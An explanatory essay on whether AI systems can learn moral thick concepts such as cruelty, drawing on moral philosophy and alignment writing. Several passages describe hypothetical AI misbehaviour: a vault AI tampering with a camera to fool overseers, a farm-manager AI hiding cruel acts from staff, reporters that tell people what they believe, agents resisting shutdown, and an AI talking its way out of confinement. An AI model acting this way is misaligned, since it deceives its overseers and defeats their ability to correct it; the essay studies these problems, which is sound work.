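A similar dispute concerns people with very good moral judgment. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that such people could judge reliably in so many new situations only if a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), critics reply that they overestimate how many situations good judgment covers, and that a wise person may still judge badly in completely new ones.

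### Breaking cruelty into parts

Elstein and Hurka accept that an outsider can't predict how people use the important thick concepts without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concepts impossible to analyse. Evaluation could help determine which cases a concept covers, whereas McDowell assumed that the descriptive part of an analysis would have to determine every case by itself.

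They suggest two kinds of analysis. In the first, a description limits which features can matter, and an evaluation picks out the ones that do. For instance, an act is selfish if it is wrong because of some feature to do with putting one's own happiness before other people's. A strict impartialist thinks it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves a little allows this but still objects to choosing 10 over 1,000. Both use the same concept of selfishness but disagree about what is wrong.

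The second kind of analysis includes a further evaluation in the description. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that cruelty can't simply mean causing deep suffering, because surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain without usually being cruel. He also thought it could be extremely cruel to debauch a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent, even if the victim never felt obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty involves causing something bad because one wants it to happen or is indifferent to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and losing a great talent is bad whether or not it hurts.

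This analysis also fits the earlier examples. Someone who kicks or taunts another person either wants to cause pain or doesn't care that they do, and forgetting to invite someone is cruel if it comes from not caring about them. An adult who refuses a child chocolate to protect the child's teeth is not indifferent to the child. So there is a pattern, but it is mostly in people's motives, which a recording of their movements may not reveal.

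An agent that used this analysis would still need to know what is bad, but it could store that knowledge once and use it again for malice, benevolence and courage. The analysis leaves open whether that knowledge follows a pattern, which is a question about thin concepts such as *bad*. Elstein and Hurka note that if thin concepts follow no general principles, the thick concepts built from them won't either.

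### Roberts's defence of irreducible concepts

Roberts argues that to reject every analysis of this sort, someone must believe both that thick concepts are shapeless and that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of saying that the act is good in some respect. Shapelessness alone isn't enough, because an analysis could define a tactful act as one that is good in virtue of features with no common shape.

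She gives examples in which tact takes opposite forms. It can be tactful to leave a conversation without drawing attention to oneself, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves them from an embarrassing mistake. We may be able to say roughly that tact involves concern for other people's feelings, but on this view we can tell which features make an act tactful only by judging each case.

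If this is right, two acts could be exactly alike in themselves and yet only one be tactful, because of a difference elsewhere. Roberts says we could guarantee the same verdict on both only by including the non-evaluative features of the entire world in the comparison. An agent watching a conversation through a camera in the room could then never be sure it had all the relevant information, however good the camera was.

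Roberts finds no decisive argument for or against shapelessness. She suggests that its defenders could appeal to examples like these and also argue that a long list of everything that makes acts tactful would not amount to a real property. The second argument matters more for metaphysics than for learning, because an agent that somehow had the list could use it to predict which acts were tactful, whether or not philosophers counted the list as a property.

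### Other concepts that resist definition

Väyrynen argues that none of this is special to moral concepts. Nobody has defined *horse* or *red* without relying on our understanding of horses or redness. We seem unable to specify what is painful without using the concept of pain. Biologists classify some body structures by how they develop and what they do, and a structure can keep the same role even if the genes or cells that normally produce it change. If no independent description fully captures any of these concepts, then the lack of one for *cruel* has nothing in particular to do with its being evaluative.

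Roberts would reply that *animal* isn't shapeless in her sense, because the property that unites animals, being an animal, is non-evaluative. Väyrynen answers that we could say the same about being cruel if *cruel* turned out not to be an evaluative term. They also classify some cases differently. Väyrynen treats *painful* as non-evaluative, while Roberts expects a defender of irreducible concepts to treat *suffering* as evaluative. Either way, a farm manager that wanted to predict cruelty would have to find out which cows were suffering.

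If Väyrynen is right, our failure to define *cruel* is weak evidence about whether an outsider could learn it, since people learn *horse* without a definition. He also thinks that many evaluative terms follow a clear pattern once the context fixes a standard. Suppose that, in some context, people are selfish if they prefer their own happiness when others would lose more than ten extra units of happiness as a result. All the selfish acts in that context then exceed the same threshold, and an outsider could apply it without thinking of the acts as selfish. The outsider would still need to know where the threshold was, and people's values may determine that.

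### Boyd's moral realism

Richard Boyd's moral realism, set out in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), is nearly the opposite of McDowell's picture. Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that some mechanism keeps together. The cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These goods tend to support one another, and attitudes such as mutual respect help keep them together. Boyd thought the word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster has gradually shaped how people use the word, just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry.

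On this view, people can learn what is good by observation and experiment, including by living under different social arrangements and seeing how well each meets human needs. They don't need a definition of "good", any more than a biologist needs a sharp definition of "species". An outsider could in principle make the same discoveries by studying what people need and how those needs interact, without having to approve of anything it found.

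Boyd's proposal is about goodness, and it doesn't show that cruelty names a cluster too. Cruel acts might cluster because of indifference to others' suffering, which could lead the same farmhand to kick a cow, taunt a colleague and leave a sick calf in the cold. If so, an agent that predicted one kind of behaviour from another would have a reason to group them. But if the different kinds of cruel act mostly have separate causes, *cruel* would be more like *tree* than *mallard*.

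Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's view with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagined a planet where people use moral words for the same purposes as we do, but a different set of properties has shaped how they use them. Boyd's account of reference implies that when we call an act good and they deny it, we are talking about different things, but most people feel that we would be disagreeing. The objection also raises a problem for an agent learning moral categories, which might discover both sets of properties and still not know which to use to decide what is good.

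### How long the description would be

Yudkowsky's position doesn't depend on whether moral categories are shapeless. A category may have a definite boundary that takes a very long message to describe. Yudkowsky wrote much about AI alignment for the website Arbital, whose entry *Value-laden* calls a category *value-laden* if an agent couldn't reliably identify its members without a lot of complicated information about what people want.

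Suppose we ask an AI to cure a patient's cancer without bad side effects. One treatment raises a thyroid-related hormone by 5%, which probably doesn't matter. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood, which probably does. An AI that knew all the biology could predict both changes without knowing which one the patient would mind. Arbital describes the boundary of "bad side effect" as "squiggly", one that would take a long message to specify even in a language with words for serotonin and the thyroid.

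In a simplified case where a treatment could affect 1,000 variables and exactly 100 of them matter, specifying which 100 takes about 464 bits, unless some pattern makes them easier to describe. A real message would also have to specify how large a change matters and which changes are worse in combination than separately. By contrast, "all of them" is very short. Arbital therefore suggests that it may be easier to tell an AI to keep every kind of side effect small and ask the user about the rest than to describe the side effects people care about.

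Arbital's example of poison shows that a category can be more or less value-laden. An AI could learn from biology what each substance does to the body, but not which effects people consider bad enough to call the substance a poison. People might disagree about whether vodka is a poison. Many chemotherapy drugs kill healthy cells, yet we call them medicines because of what they are for. But people disagree much less about cyanide, and an agent that knew only which substances kill people in small doses would get most of the category right.

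In another example, programmers teach an AI the category *person* by telling it that Alice, Bob and Carol are people and that rocks, shoes and cats are not. They aren't sure about chimpanzees, dolphins or the AI itself, so they tell it to ask if one of those cases comes up. They forget to mention a cryonically suspended brain, which is preserved at very low temperature in the hope of reviving the person later. By many physical measures, this brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest category that fits the examples would probably exclude it. Arbital argues that the AI should presume the brain is a person until someone shows otherwise, because harming it might destroy someone who could live again.

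The frozen brain example shows that a category can fit every example and still not be the one the programmers had in mind. The intended category could still have a short description. "Anything that still preserves someone's memories and character" is short and would include the brain if freezing preserved those things, although the AI would need to know what memories and character are. The programmers might also disagree about whether the brain belongs in the category, which would leave no settled boundary for the AI to learn.

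### If the agent has a good model of people

A message that is long in the language of biology may be short for an agent that already understands people. Let ℓ(C | B) be the length of the shortest message that specifies a category C to an agent with a good model of biology, B, and let M be a good model of people. Apart from a small fixed cost,

ℓ(C | B) ≤ ℓ(M | B) + ℓ(C | B, M).

The model of people may be enormous, but an agent that needs it to predict the farmer will acquire it anyway. The last term could then be quite short. For example, the farmer might only have to say, "Avoid anything I would object to if I knew about it." What he would object to is a fact about him, just as his serotonin level is. Arbital's argument is that the boundary of a value-laden category remains complicated even when an agent knows the facts. This argument is therefore much more convincing for an agent that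 knows a lot of biology than for one that also knows a lot about people.

McDowell's argument doesn't exclude this either. An agent that models what the villagers care about has tried to understand their admiration, so it isn't the kind of outsider he had in mind. The machine that thinks in quantum fields is a harder case for him. It could simulate every villager and predict each use of the word "cruel" without making sense of anybody's values. If predicting how people use a word is enough to master it, the machine is a counterexample to his second premise.

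A defender of McDowell could reply that the machine has learned only what the villagers *call* cruel. Elstein and Hurka distinguish what a community thinks a thick concept applies to from what the concept actually applies to. We can learn the first by studying the community's evaluations, but the second depends on which evaluations are correct. For example, if an agent learned whose suffering counts from a slave-owning society, it would learn that society's mistakes too.

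The farmer's instruction would also need more detail. It would have to specify whether the agent should consider what he would object to when tired or when rested, and how much he would need to know. The agent might also explain a harmful plan so cleverly that he wouldn't object. Addressing each of these problems would make the instruction longer, and deciding what counts as a fair explanation may itself require a value-laden category. Still, describing when to trust someone's judgment could take far less information than listing every judgment they would make.

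### Shapelessness by degrees

If *cruel* is completely shapeless, no amount of physical or biological data would give an agent a rule for it. The agent would need evaluative responses of its own, or a model of somebody who had them. If *cruel* has a shape, an agent could in principle learn it without any moral outlook, but only if its data contained the pattern and the agent had some reason to look for it. A dairy manager whose only goal was milk production might have the data but no reason to look for the pattern.

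Complete shapelessness seems unlikely, since even Roberts allows that we may be able to say roughly what sort of thing a thick concept applies to. A more useful question may be how much a rule stated in a given language shortens the record of people's verdicts. Suppose people have judged 10,000 acts and consider half of them cruel. Recording their verdicts without a rule takes about 10,000 bits. If a 200-bit rule about injuries and cries gets 95% of the verdicts right, specifying the 500 exceptions takes about 2,860 bits, for a total of about 3,060. If a 300-bit rule that also mentions motives gets 99% right, the total is about 1,100.

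These numbers are invented, but they show how the same category can look almost random to one agent and fairly regular to another. A manager that represents only gait, appetite and milk may find hardly any pattern in which acts the farmer calls cruel. One that also represents what the farmhands want, and what they don't care about, may find a pattern with only a few exceptions to remember.

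## Learning moral categories by predicting people

If a farmhand kicks a cow for fun, one colleague may resign, another may phone the vet, and a neighbour who hears about it may stop buying the farm's milk. All three react because the kick seems cruel to them. An agent that needs to predict these reactions therefore has a reason to track what people will call cruel, even if it has no interest in cows. This is probably the strongest argument that a capable agent must track moral categories. The argument could succeed even if *cruel* is shapeless, because the pattern the agent needs is in how people respond.

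The argument rests on the assumptions that the agent has to predict people in some detail and that the easiest way to model them well is to use their own categories.

### When a model of people needs their categories

Some agents barely need to predict people. A machine that mixes feed according to collar readings can ignore the farmer. Wentworth mostly wants to use powerful AI for hard science and engineering at first, which he thinks requires little reasoning about people. Language models are at the other extreme, because they learn by predicting what people write. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that such systems have to understand very early in their development what people mean by "helpful" and "honest".

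Whether an agent's most compact model uses people's categories depends on how many different reactions it has to forecast. Suppose the farm manager wants to forecast ten reactions to how farmhands treat the cows, and each reaction depends on the act only through whether people consider it cruel. Say a rule for working out their verdict takes 300 bits, and recording how often each reaction follows each verdict takes another 20 bits per reaction. Ten separate rules would take 10 × 320 = 3,200 bits, while storing the verdict rule once and using it for all ten forecasts would take 300 + 10 × 20 = 500. With numbers like these, a manager with limited memory does much better if it has a variable for the verdict.

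If resignations were the only reaction that mattered, the manager would save nothing this way. It might then have a variable only for how likely a colleague is to resign, which also depends on wages.

The saving also shrinks if the verdict doesn't cause the reactions. People might get angry at the sight of blood and say "cruel" afterwards to explain it. The manager would then do better with the category *upsetting to watch*, which includes surgery and leaves out a quiet taunt. But people often calm down when they learn that what looked like a kick was a stumble, so their judgments about motives seem to have some independent effect on their reactions.

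### What people profess and what they do

People often act against the values they profess. Someone may say that no animal should suffer for food and then buy the cheapest eggs. Some critics conclude that humans have no coherent set of values for an agent to find, and that a good model of people would focus on what their choices reveal.

Someone who buys the cheapest eggs may also vote to ban cages, criticise a neighbour who keeps hens badly and feel embarrassed when a friend sees the receipt. An agent that must predict votes and conversations as well as purchases needs to represent both the values people profess and the ones their choices reveal. Professed values can help with these predictions even when they are inconsistent, because people describe themselves in terms of them and sometimes act on those descriptions.

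Defenders of the argument also expect a good predictor to represent what people would value if they thought longer. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often predict some of what she will care about as an adult, and a teacher who knows the answer to a maths problem can better predict the mistakes students will make. The comparison with maths is less convincing for values, because people who think longer about animals may still disagree with each other. A predictor can cope with such disagreement by forecasting each person separately, but the disagreement is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to find a single human view of cruelty inside the predictor.

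### Cruel and "cruel"

To predict a quarrel over a heifer, the manager needs to know who each neighbour thinks owns her, but not necessarily who actually owns her. Similarly, predicting people depends on knowing what they will call cruel, which may differ from what is cruel.

Hare described this way of using moral words in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In what he called the *inverted-commas* use, a speaker alludes to other people's value judgments without making one. For example, a vegan inspector might tell a colleague that a farm is "humane", meaning only that it meets the standards most farmers call humane.

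An agent that learns moral categories just to predict people needs to learn only what those people call cruel or good. If one village condemns cockfighting as cruel and another considers it good sport, an agent that trades with both needs a separate category for what each village will call cruel. It also needs a category for what is actually cruel only if actual cruelty helps to explain the villagers' verdicts. A moral realist such as Boyd might think it does, since he holds that goodness itself has shaped how people use the word "good".

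An agent can be very skilled at using a concept to describe other people's judgments without accepting the concept itself. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams described an ethnographer who studies a community sympathetically. The ethnographer understands the point of its concepts well enough to anticipate how people will apply them and to join in their discussions, but he may not accept the concepts as his own. For example, he might see exactly why the villagers consider a woman unchaste and still refuse to call her that.

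The ethnographer can track the villagers' category and reason with it without caring about it. The same could be true of a farm manager. If its aim is to prevent resignations, hiding a cruel act from the staff works just as well as preventing the act, and it can use its knowledge of what they call cruel to choose which acts to hide.

### Two ways to answer a question

To guard against this, the farmer might train the manager to answer questions about what happens in the barn. But an agent can learn to report either what is true or what the questioner will believe, and the two can look the same during training. This happens even with questions that have nothing to do with morality.

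*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI's model must reflect the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. So Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

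People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A *direct translator* converts what the AI's model represents into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the AI's actions.

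The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the person would be wrong. If the tampering is good enough to fool the person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator, because it copies them. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1% of them wrong. A direct translator disagrees with 100 of the labels, and specifying which ones takes about 800 bits. A simulator that predicted every mistake would not need those bits. A learner looking for the shortest complete description of the labels would therefore choose the simulator, unless the simulator's rule was at least 800 bits longer than the translator's.

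Removing mistakes from the training answers doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* discusses a language model that answers a question about broken mirrors by repeating what people tend to say. If its trainers eliminate every error from their answers, telling the truth and telling people what they believe will earn the same score, so the model could learn either.

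If the farmer asks whether anyone has been cruel to the cows, a human simulator would answer as the farmer would after watching the barn video, so it would miss a farmhand who starves a calf out of spite but stays off camera. A direct translator would have to use what the manager represents about the calf's hunger and the farmhand's motives.

Cruelty raises a difficulty that the diamond doesn't. Christiano and colleagues chose a question with a plain factual answer, and they expect each variable in a person's model of the world to be some function of the variables in the AI's model. If *cruel* is shapeless, the only manageable function from the manager's variables to cruelty may be one that relies on somebody's judgment. The best available translator would then have to simulate a person, preferably one who knew what the farmhand had done.

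### Removing the human

Nobody actually makes the judgment that he *would* make if he knew everything relevant, so an agent's prediction of that judgment can't be checked. The "remove the human" argument concerns what an agent does when no one can check its prediction.

Suppose trainers reward an agent whenever its moral verdicts match a philosopher's. The agent could match them by modelling what she believes. If it represented the world as quantum fields, it could also match them by predicting how the air vibrates near her chair. Both methods would get a perfect score in training. But once she left the room, the air there would no longer carry her voice. An agent using the second method would still turn its physical predictions into verdicts and act on them, although they no longer had anything to do with ethics.

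Engineers routinely test a system on cases they kept out of its training, and such a test would catch the agent that listens to the air. The philosopher could let it work alone for a week and then judge a random sample of its decisions herself. Hardly any of its verdicts would match hers. The test is less useful for decisions too complicated for her to judge, which are the ones people would most want the agent's help with.

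The example also depends on an agent with extraordinarily detailed physical information. Knowing what authors tend to believe would help a system that learns from millions of unrelated documents far more than knowing where each author was sitting, so the system is more likely to model beliefs than air. The more realistic worry is that it learns a close stand-in for human judgment, such as a variable for what *sounds* acceptable, that fails only when someone makes a bad act sound acceptable.

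### Extending a concept to a strange case

An agent could learn exactly how people use a word today and still not know how they will use it in a situation nobody has met before. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, makes this argument in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a note based on conversations with the researcher Alex Flint and others. The plan in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is to teach an AI human concepts through purely factual questions and leave the value judgments to people. Miles replies that people revise their concepts when they face a strange enough situation, and that how they revise them depends on their values, so a dataset that leaves out values can't determine the revision.

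Flint and others develop the idea in *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* with the example of a paragliding event where everyone distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several ways that fitted the facts and their earlier usage, and they chose according to their goals.

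Their other example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would still work, but the dog's molecules would be reversed too, so it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Turning a diamond into its mirror image wouldn't affect anything people value about diamonds. Flint and others think an AI would need to know a lot about our values to treat the two cases differently. This example is weaker than the paragliding one, where no further fact about the foreign pilot would have settled how to classify her. An AI that knew enough biology could predict that the dog would starve, and people already agree that a dog that can't digest food isn't healthy.

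They also try to show that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from factual data alone. Suppose a method always produced a reporter that never answered "yes" wrongly and answered "yes" to at least one case beyond its training data. We could add that case to the data and run the method again. If the method never got stuck, it could in principle continue until it had answered every case correctly, including those where people would have to consult their values. They find it hard to believe that factual data could contain that much information, but they haven't proved that it couldn't.

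Realistic methods make mistakes, which would build up. If each new answer is 99.9% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 new answers are all correct is only about 37%. A critic also suggests that the reporter could leave unclear cases unanswered. An AI that guards a diamond doesn't need to decide whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom is the same diamond, because it can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone. Flint and others reply that an AI needs to know our values to recognise which cases are unclear. This seems only partly right, since an AI could be cautious about anything unfamiliar. But it would then reject many harmless plans, and it would still need some idea of which kinds of unfamiliarity matter.

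The argument applies most directly to an AI that learns only from factual questions. An agent that predicts people also sees how they have extended their concepts, for example when courts had to decide, after the aeroplane was invented, how far up a landowner's property went. It can learn a good deal about people's values from cases like this, but it might still be unable to predict the next extension, particularly if people haven't yet decided what they want.

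### Human-like philosophy

Much of what philosophers do is extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. They propose an account of knowledge or right action, test it on odd examples, and adjust the account or their intuitions until the two fit. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to do this constantly, because they will meet many situations where existing practice gives no clear guidance.

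He calls the philosophy he wants from them "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no correct way to do some of it. For example, two people who start from the same moral practices could extend them differently when deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and perhaps nothing makes one of them right. People may still want an AI to extend the practices their way, even if they can't describe it. Teaching an AI to do this could be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Herman similarly thought people learn moral salience through upbringing.

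Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to reason in this way, since a system that understood people well enough could predict how they would extend a concept. He mainly worries about whether such a system would be disposed to reason this way when deciding how to act. Similarly, Williams's ethnographer can predict how the villagers will extend the concept of chastity and then ignore their conclusion in his own life.

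Carlsmith also thinks many unclear cases matter less than clear ones. A self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation may or may not count as alive, but the features that make it borderline also make it less like the living things people value. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. He worries more about manipulation. A superintelligent AI could influence people in ways that no existing practice covers and that people don't understand, so it would have to extend the concept of manipulation. It could also start using these kinds of influence long before anyone had settled whether they count as manipulation.

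### Clusters and their edges

Wentworth answers arguments like Miles's by saying that people may revise a definition without changing the concept behind it. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* uses the example of a nail factory. The weight of the factory's output is a good measure of how many nails it makes, as long as it makes ordinary nails. If the owner paid the managers by weight, they could make a few enormous nails. An owner who then stopped using weight would still want the same thing, but would have learned that weight was a poor proxy for it.

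On Wentworth's view, words refer to clusters of similar things, and definitions are attempts to separate the clusters with a few straight cuts. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* gives "feathered flying things" as a definition of birds. This definition works if it leads the listener to the right cluster, even though ostriches don't fly. Similarly, when Putnam objected that surgeons before anaesthesia caused great suffering without being cruel, he was correcting a definition of cruelty. Most people who accept his objection wouldn't say it changed their concept of it.

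The reply works less well in the case of the foreign pilot. *Licensed* and *experienced* are both reasonable clusters, and at the paragliding event they had happened to contain the same people. When someone belonged to only one, the organisers had to decide which had mattered to them.

Another critic objects that the clusters themselves aren't perfectly stable. An agent that learned from slightly different data would place a cluster slightly differently and give it a slightly different size and shape. It would still be basically the same cluster, but decisions often depend on its edges, which can contain a surprisingly large share of the possible cases. Imagine a cluster as a ball with cases spread evenly through it. The fraction of cases in the outermost 1% of its radius is

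1 − 0.99ᵈ,

where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions this is about 2%, but in 100 dimensions it is about 63%. Two agents whose clusters had the same centre and differed in radius by only 1% could therefore disagree about most of the possible cases in the larger one. Wentworth could answer that real cases aren't spread evenly, and that few of them lie near an edge if the clusters are far apart. Hardly anything in the world is halfway between a bird and a horse.

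How much a concept's edges matter also depends on what an agent does with the concept. Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. He suspects the second requires a much closer match with the human concept. He also imagines Bob and Sally, who disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched cases but agree in nearly all everyday ones. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the small difference between their concepts isn't by itself a reason to distrust Bob. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty might be trustworthy for the same reason, provided it used the concept to rule out dishonest actions and didn't search for actions at the concept's edge.

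A farm manager that wanted to cut costs without losing staff would have a reason to look for the cheapest treatment of the cows that nobody would quite call cruel. The cases it chose would therefore be much closer to the edge of what people call cruel than the ones it had learned from.

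## Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

The farmer finds some of the manager's weekly reports easy to understand and others hard. The difference depends on how the farmer thinks as well as on the reports. A *reflective concept* is one whose boundary depends partly on the internal workings of the mind that uses it. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to differ from people over these concepts more than over any others, and he considers human values heavily reflective.

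### From electrons to effort

Yudkowsky set out this view in 2024, in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. When an AI only has to predict the natural world, he expects its concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones, and he wouldn't be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts of actions and of what objects let an agent do. A person can push a gate, climb it or lean on it. An AI farm manager that opens gates, milk valves and feed hoppers by electrical signal might group all three together and leave out a gate that only opens by hand.

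Yudkowsky expects the largest differences where a concept involves facts about the AI's own internals, as *easy to understand* does. An AI might draw this concept's boundary differently. It might also lack the concept, because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. Yudkowsky adds that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have something similar.

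Suppose the manager can report a week's milk either as a chart or as a list of 2,800 weights, two a day for each of 200 cows. The farmer finds the chart much easier to read, because people see shapes at a glance but can keep only a few numbers in mind at once. The manager can read either in a fraction of a second, and may do better with the list because the chart leaves out the decimals.

Clarity depends partly on the reader, though people usually talk about it as a property of the text alone. Yudkowsky thinks most people can't tell when a boundary depends on their own minds, so they project it onto the world. One way to check is to imagine that the mind changes while the thing stays the same. If a farmer who was confused by a list of numbers took a statistics course, the list might become easy to understand without any number changing, but the course wouldn't affect whether something is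 an electron.

Others in the discussion suggested *appealing* as another reflective concept, and *apple*, *gluon* and *marriage* as concepts that aren't reflective. One person objected to including *marriage* in the second group. After an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say that a couple had never married, while someone else would say they had. But this disagreement is about which rules to apply. A clerk could look up the answer under either set of rules without considering her own mind, so people can disagree about a concept even when it isn't reflective.

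Yudkowsky's earlier statement was much stronger. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and made no exception for electrons. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) It isn't clear whether he changed his mind or was just more precise in 2024, but the later version is easier to test. Finding a clean variable for electrons in an AI would be evidence against only the 2022 statement. Evidence against the 2024 version would be an AI that sorted its own tasks by something that worked much like human effort.

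### Four ways to depend on the user

Some concepts can apply to a thing when one mind uses them but not when another does, unlike *electron*, which applies to the same things whichever mind uses it. This can happen for different reasons, some of which cause an outsider much more trouble than others.

*Indexical* concepts, such as *I*, *here* and *now*, refer to whoever is using them, or to where and when they are. In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), the philosopher John Perry explained why people can't do without them. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he only stopped to fix the sack when he realised "I am making a mess". A farm manager may similarly need to know that it is itself the controller that has jammed gate 4, not merely that some controller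 has.

An outsider can easily learn an indexical such as "my", because the rule for what it refers to is the same for everyone. Copying a wish that contains one is risky, because the word then refers to whoever copied it. If an AI adopted a farmer's wish "I want to control my own future" word for word, it would want control over its own future, not his.

A *response-dependent* concept applies to a thing because of the responses that thing produces. Something is disgusting if it disgusts typical people in normal conditions, and on some accounts something is red if it looks red to them. Dung disgusts people but not flies, so we have to specify whose responses count. Once we do, an outsider can study those responses. A manager with a light sensor and no colour vision could learn which mixtures of wavelengths people call red, though the category might look arbitrary to it, since very different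 mixtures can look the same to a human eye.

Some concepts depend on self-knowledge. People learn what *effort* and *willpower* are partly by struggling with tasks and giving in to temptation. One commenter suggested that an AI might instead think about how much electrical power or how many computing threads a task needs. Like effort, these often increase with the difficulty of the task, but a machine needn't find a task more tiresome each time it repeats it. An AI that treated effort as power consumption might understand why someone puts off a complicated tax return, but not why they put off a short, dull phone call.

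The philosopher Ian Hacking studied *looping kinds*, classifications that change the people they classify. Unlike electrons, which don't react to what physicists call them, people who learn that experts have put them in a category may see themselves and behave differently. The experts may then have to revise the category.

Looping can make two perfect predictors disagree. Suppose a farmhand's colleagues stop helping him if the manager records him as careless. He makes eight mistakes a month with the label and three without it. If *careless* means making more than five mistakes a month, a manager that labels him careless is right, and so is a manager that doesn't. The theorems about equally good predictors don't cover this case, because they assume both agents predict the same events, and here each agent's label changes how many mistakes he makes.

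### Describing a mind from outside

An outsider could still describe a concept that depends on human minds. One commenter argues that someone who met an intelligent alien species could in principle learn to predict what it found easy to understand, what it valued and what it considered ethical. This wouldn't require the mental machinery that people use to reflect on themselves. People tend to predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's situation, but an AI wouldn't have to do the same.

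In the notation above, the commenter holds m fixed. C(report, farmer) depends on the report and on facts about the farmer, which the manager can learn as it learns any other facts about him. C(report, manager) is separate, and the manager may have no use for it. So Yudkowsky could be right that an AI's own thinking involves nothing like effort, even if the AI predicts the farmer's efforts perfectly.

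Wentworth took roughly this position when he returned to the exchange a year and a half later. He thinks it obvious that an AI wouldn't use *easy to understand* in its own thinking as people do. But he suggests, without confidence, that *easy for a human to understand* might be a natural category for any mind that predicts humans. The manager would then have the concept but use it differently. The farmer's sense of ease affects which report he reads first and when he gives up, while the manager might use ease as one number in a forecast of whether the farmer will approve a plan.

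Wentworth concludes that people can't work out how an AI will use such a concept by imagining themselves in its place. They could still refer to the concept when they instruct the AI, as long as they didn't assume that having the concept would make the AI care about it.

An AI that has to persuade people also has a practical reason to acquire the concept. The commenter suggests that an AI without it might fail to talk its way out of confinement, because it would choose arguments too complicated for its human guard to follow. The argument from predicting people applies here too, at least to agents that often deal with people.

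But describing a mind from outside probably takes more data and is more likely to go wrong in unfamiliar cases. A neighbour can guess whether a new kind of chart will confuse the farmer by looking at it herself, since her eyes and memory work much as his do. The manager has to extrapolate from reports the farmer has already read. This is a matter of degree, since people also differ from one another, but two farmers have far more in common than a farmer and a data centre.

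### Is readiness to accept correction reflective?

An AI is *corrigible* if it reliably cooperates with the people who want to correct it, even when its goals aren't quite what they intended. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, researchers proposed this aim in 2014. It is difficult to achieve because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a consistent way to specify an agent that would accept being shut down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown, and didn't find one.

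Yudkowsky considers corrigibility heavily reflective and thinks it may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* raises the possibility that this core would be the same if aliens were building a corrigible AI, or if one AI were building another. To find it, an AI might imagine that it was prone to mistakes and was building a second AI, then ask how it would want that AI to behave.

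Wentworth agrees that this route to the concept is extremely reflective, but doubts that the concept itself is. The second AI would presumably behave in some particular way, and people might be able to describe that behaviour directly. His candidate description draws on the difference between an agent's final goals and the goals it pursues as a means to them. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he has to go out for cocoa powder first, he can't smash the eggs on his way to the shop, because he still needs them for the cake.

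A restaurant adds more constraints. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting anything that might be useful. Other chefs share the kitchen, so he puts the eggs back where the others will look, or tells them where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has only goals of this kind. It would avoid obstructing other agents' goals, behave predictably and keep them informed, much as a corrigible AI should.

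Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicts that an AI with no final goal would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything, and he sees no reason for it to respect people who want something else. The reply was that the AI would build such things only where this didn't interfere with a wide range of other goals. This holds only if one set of constraints protects most goals, which nobody has shown.

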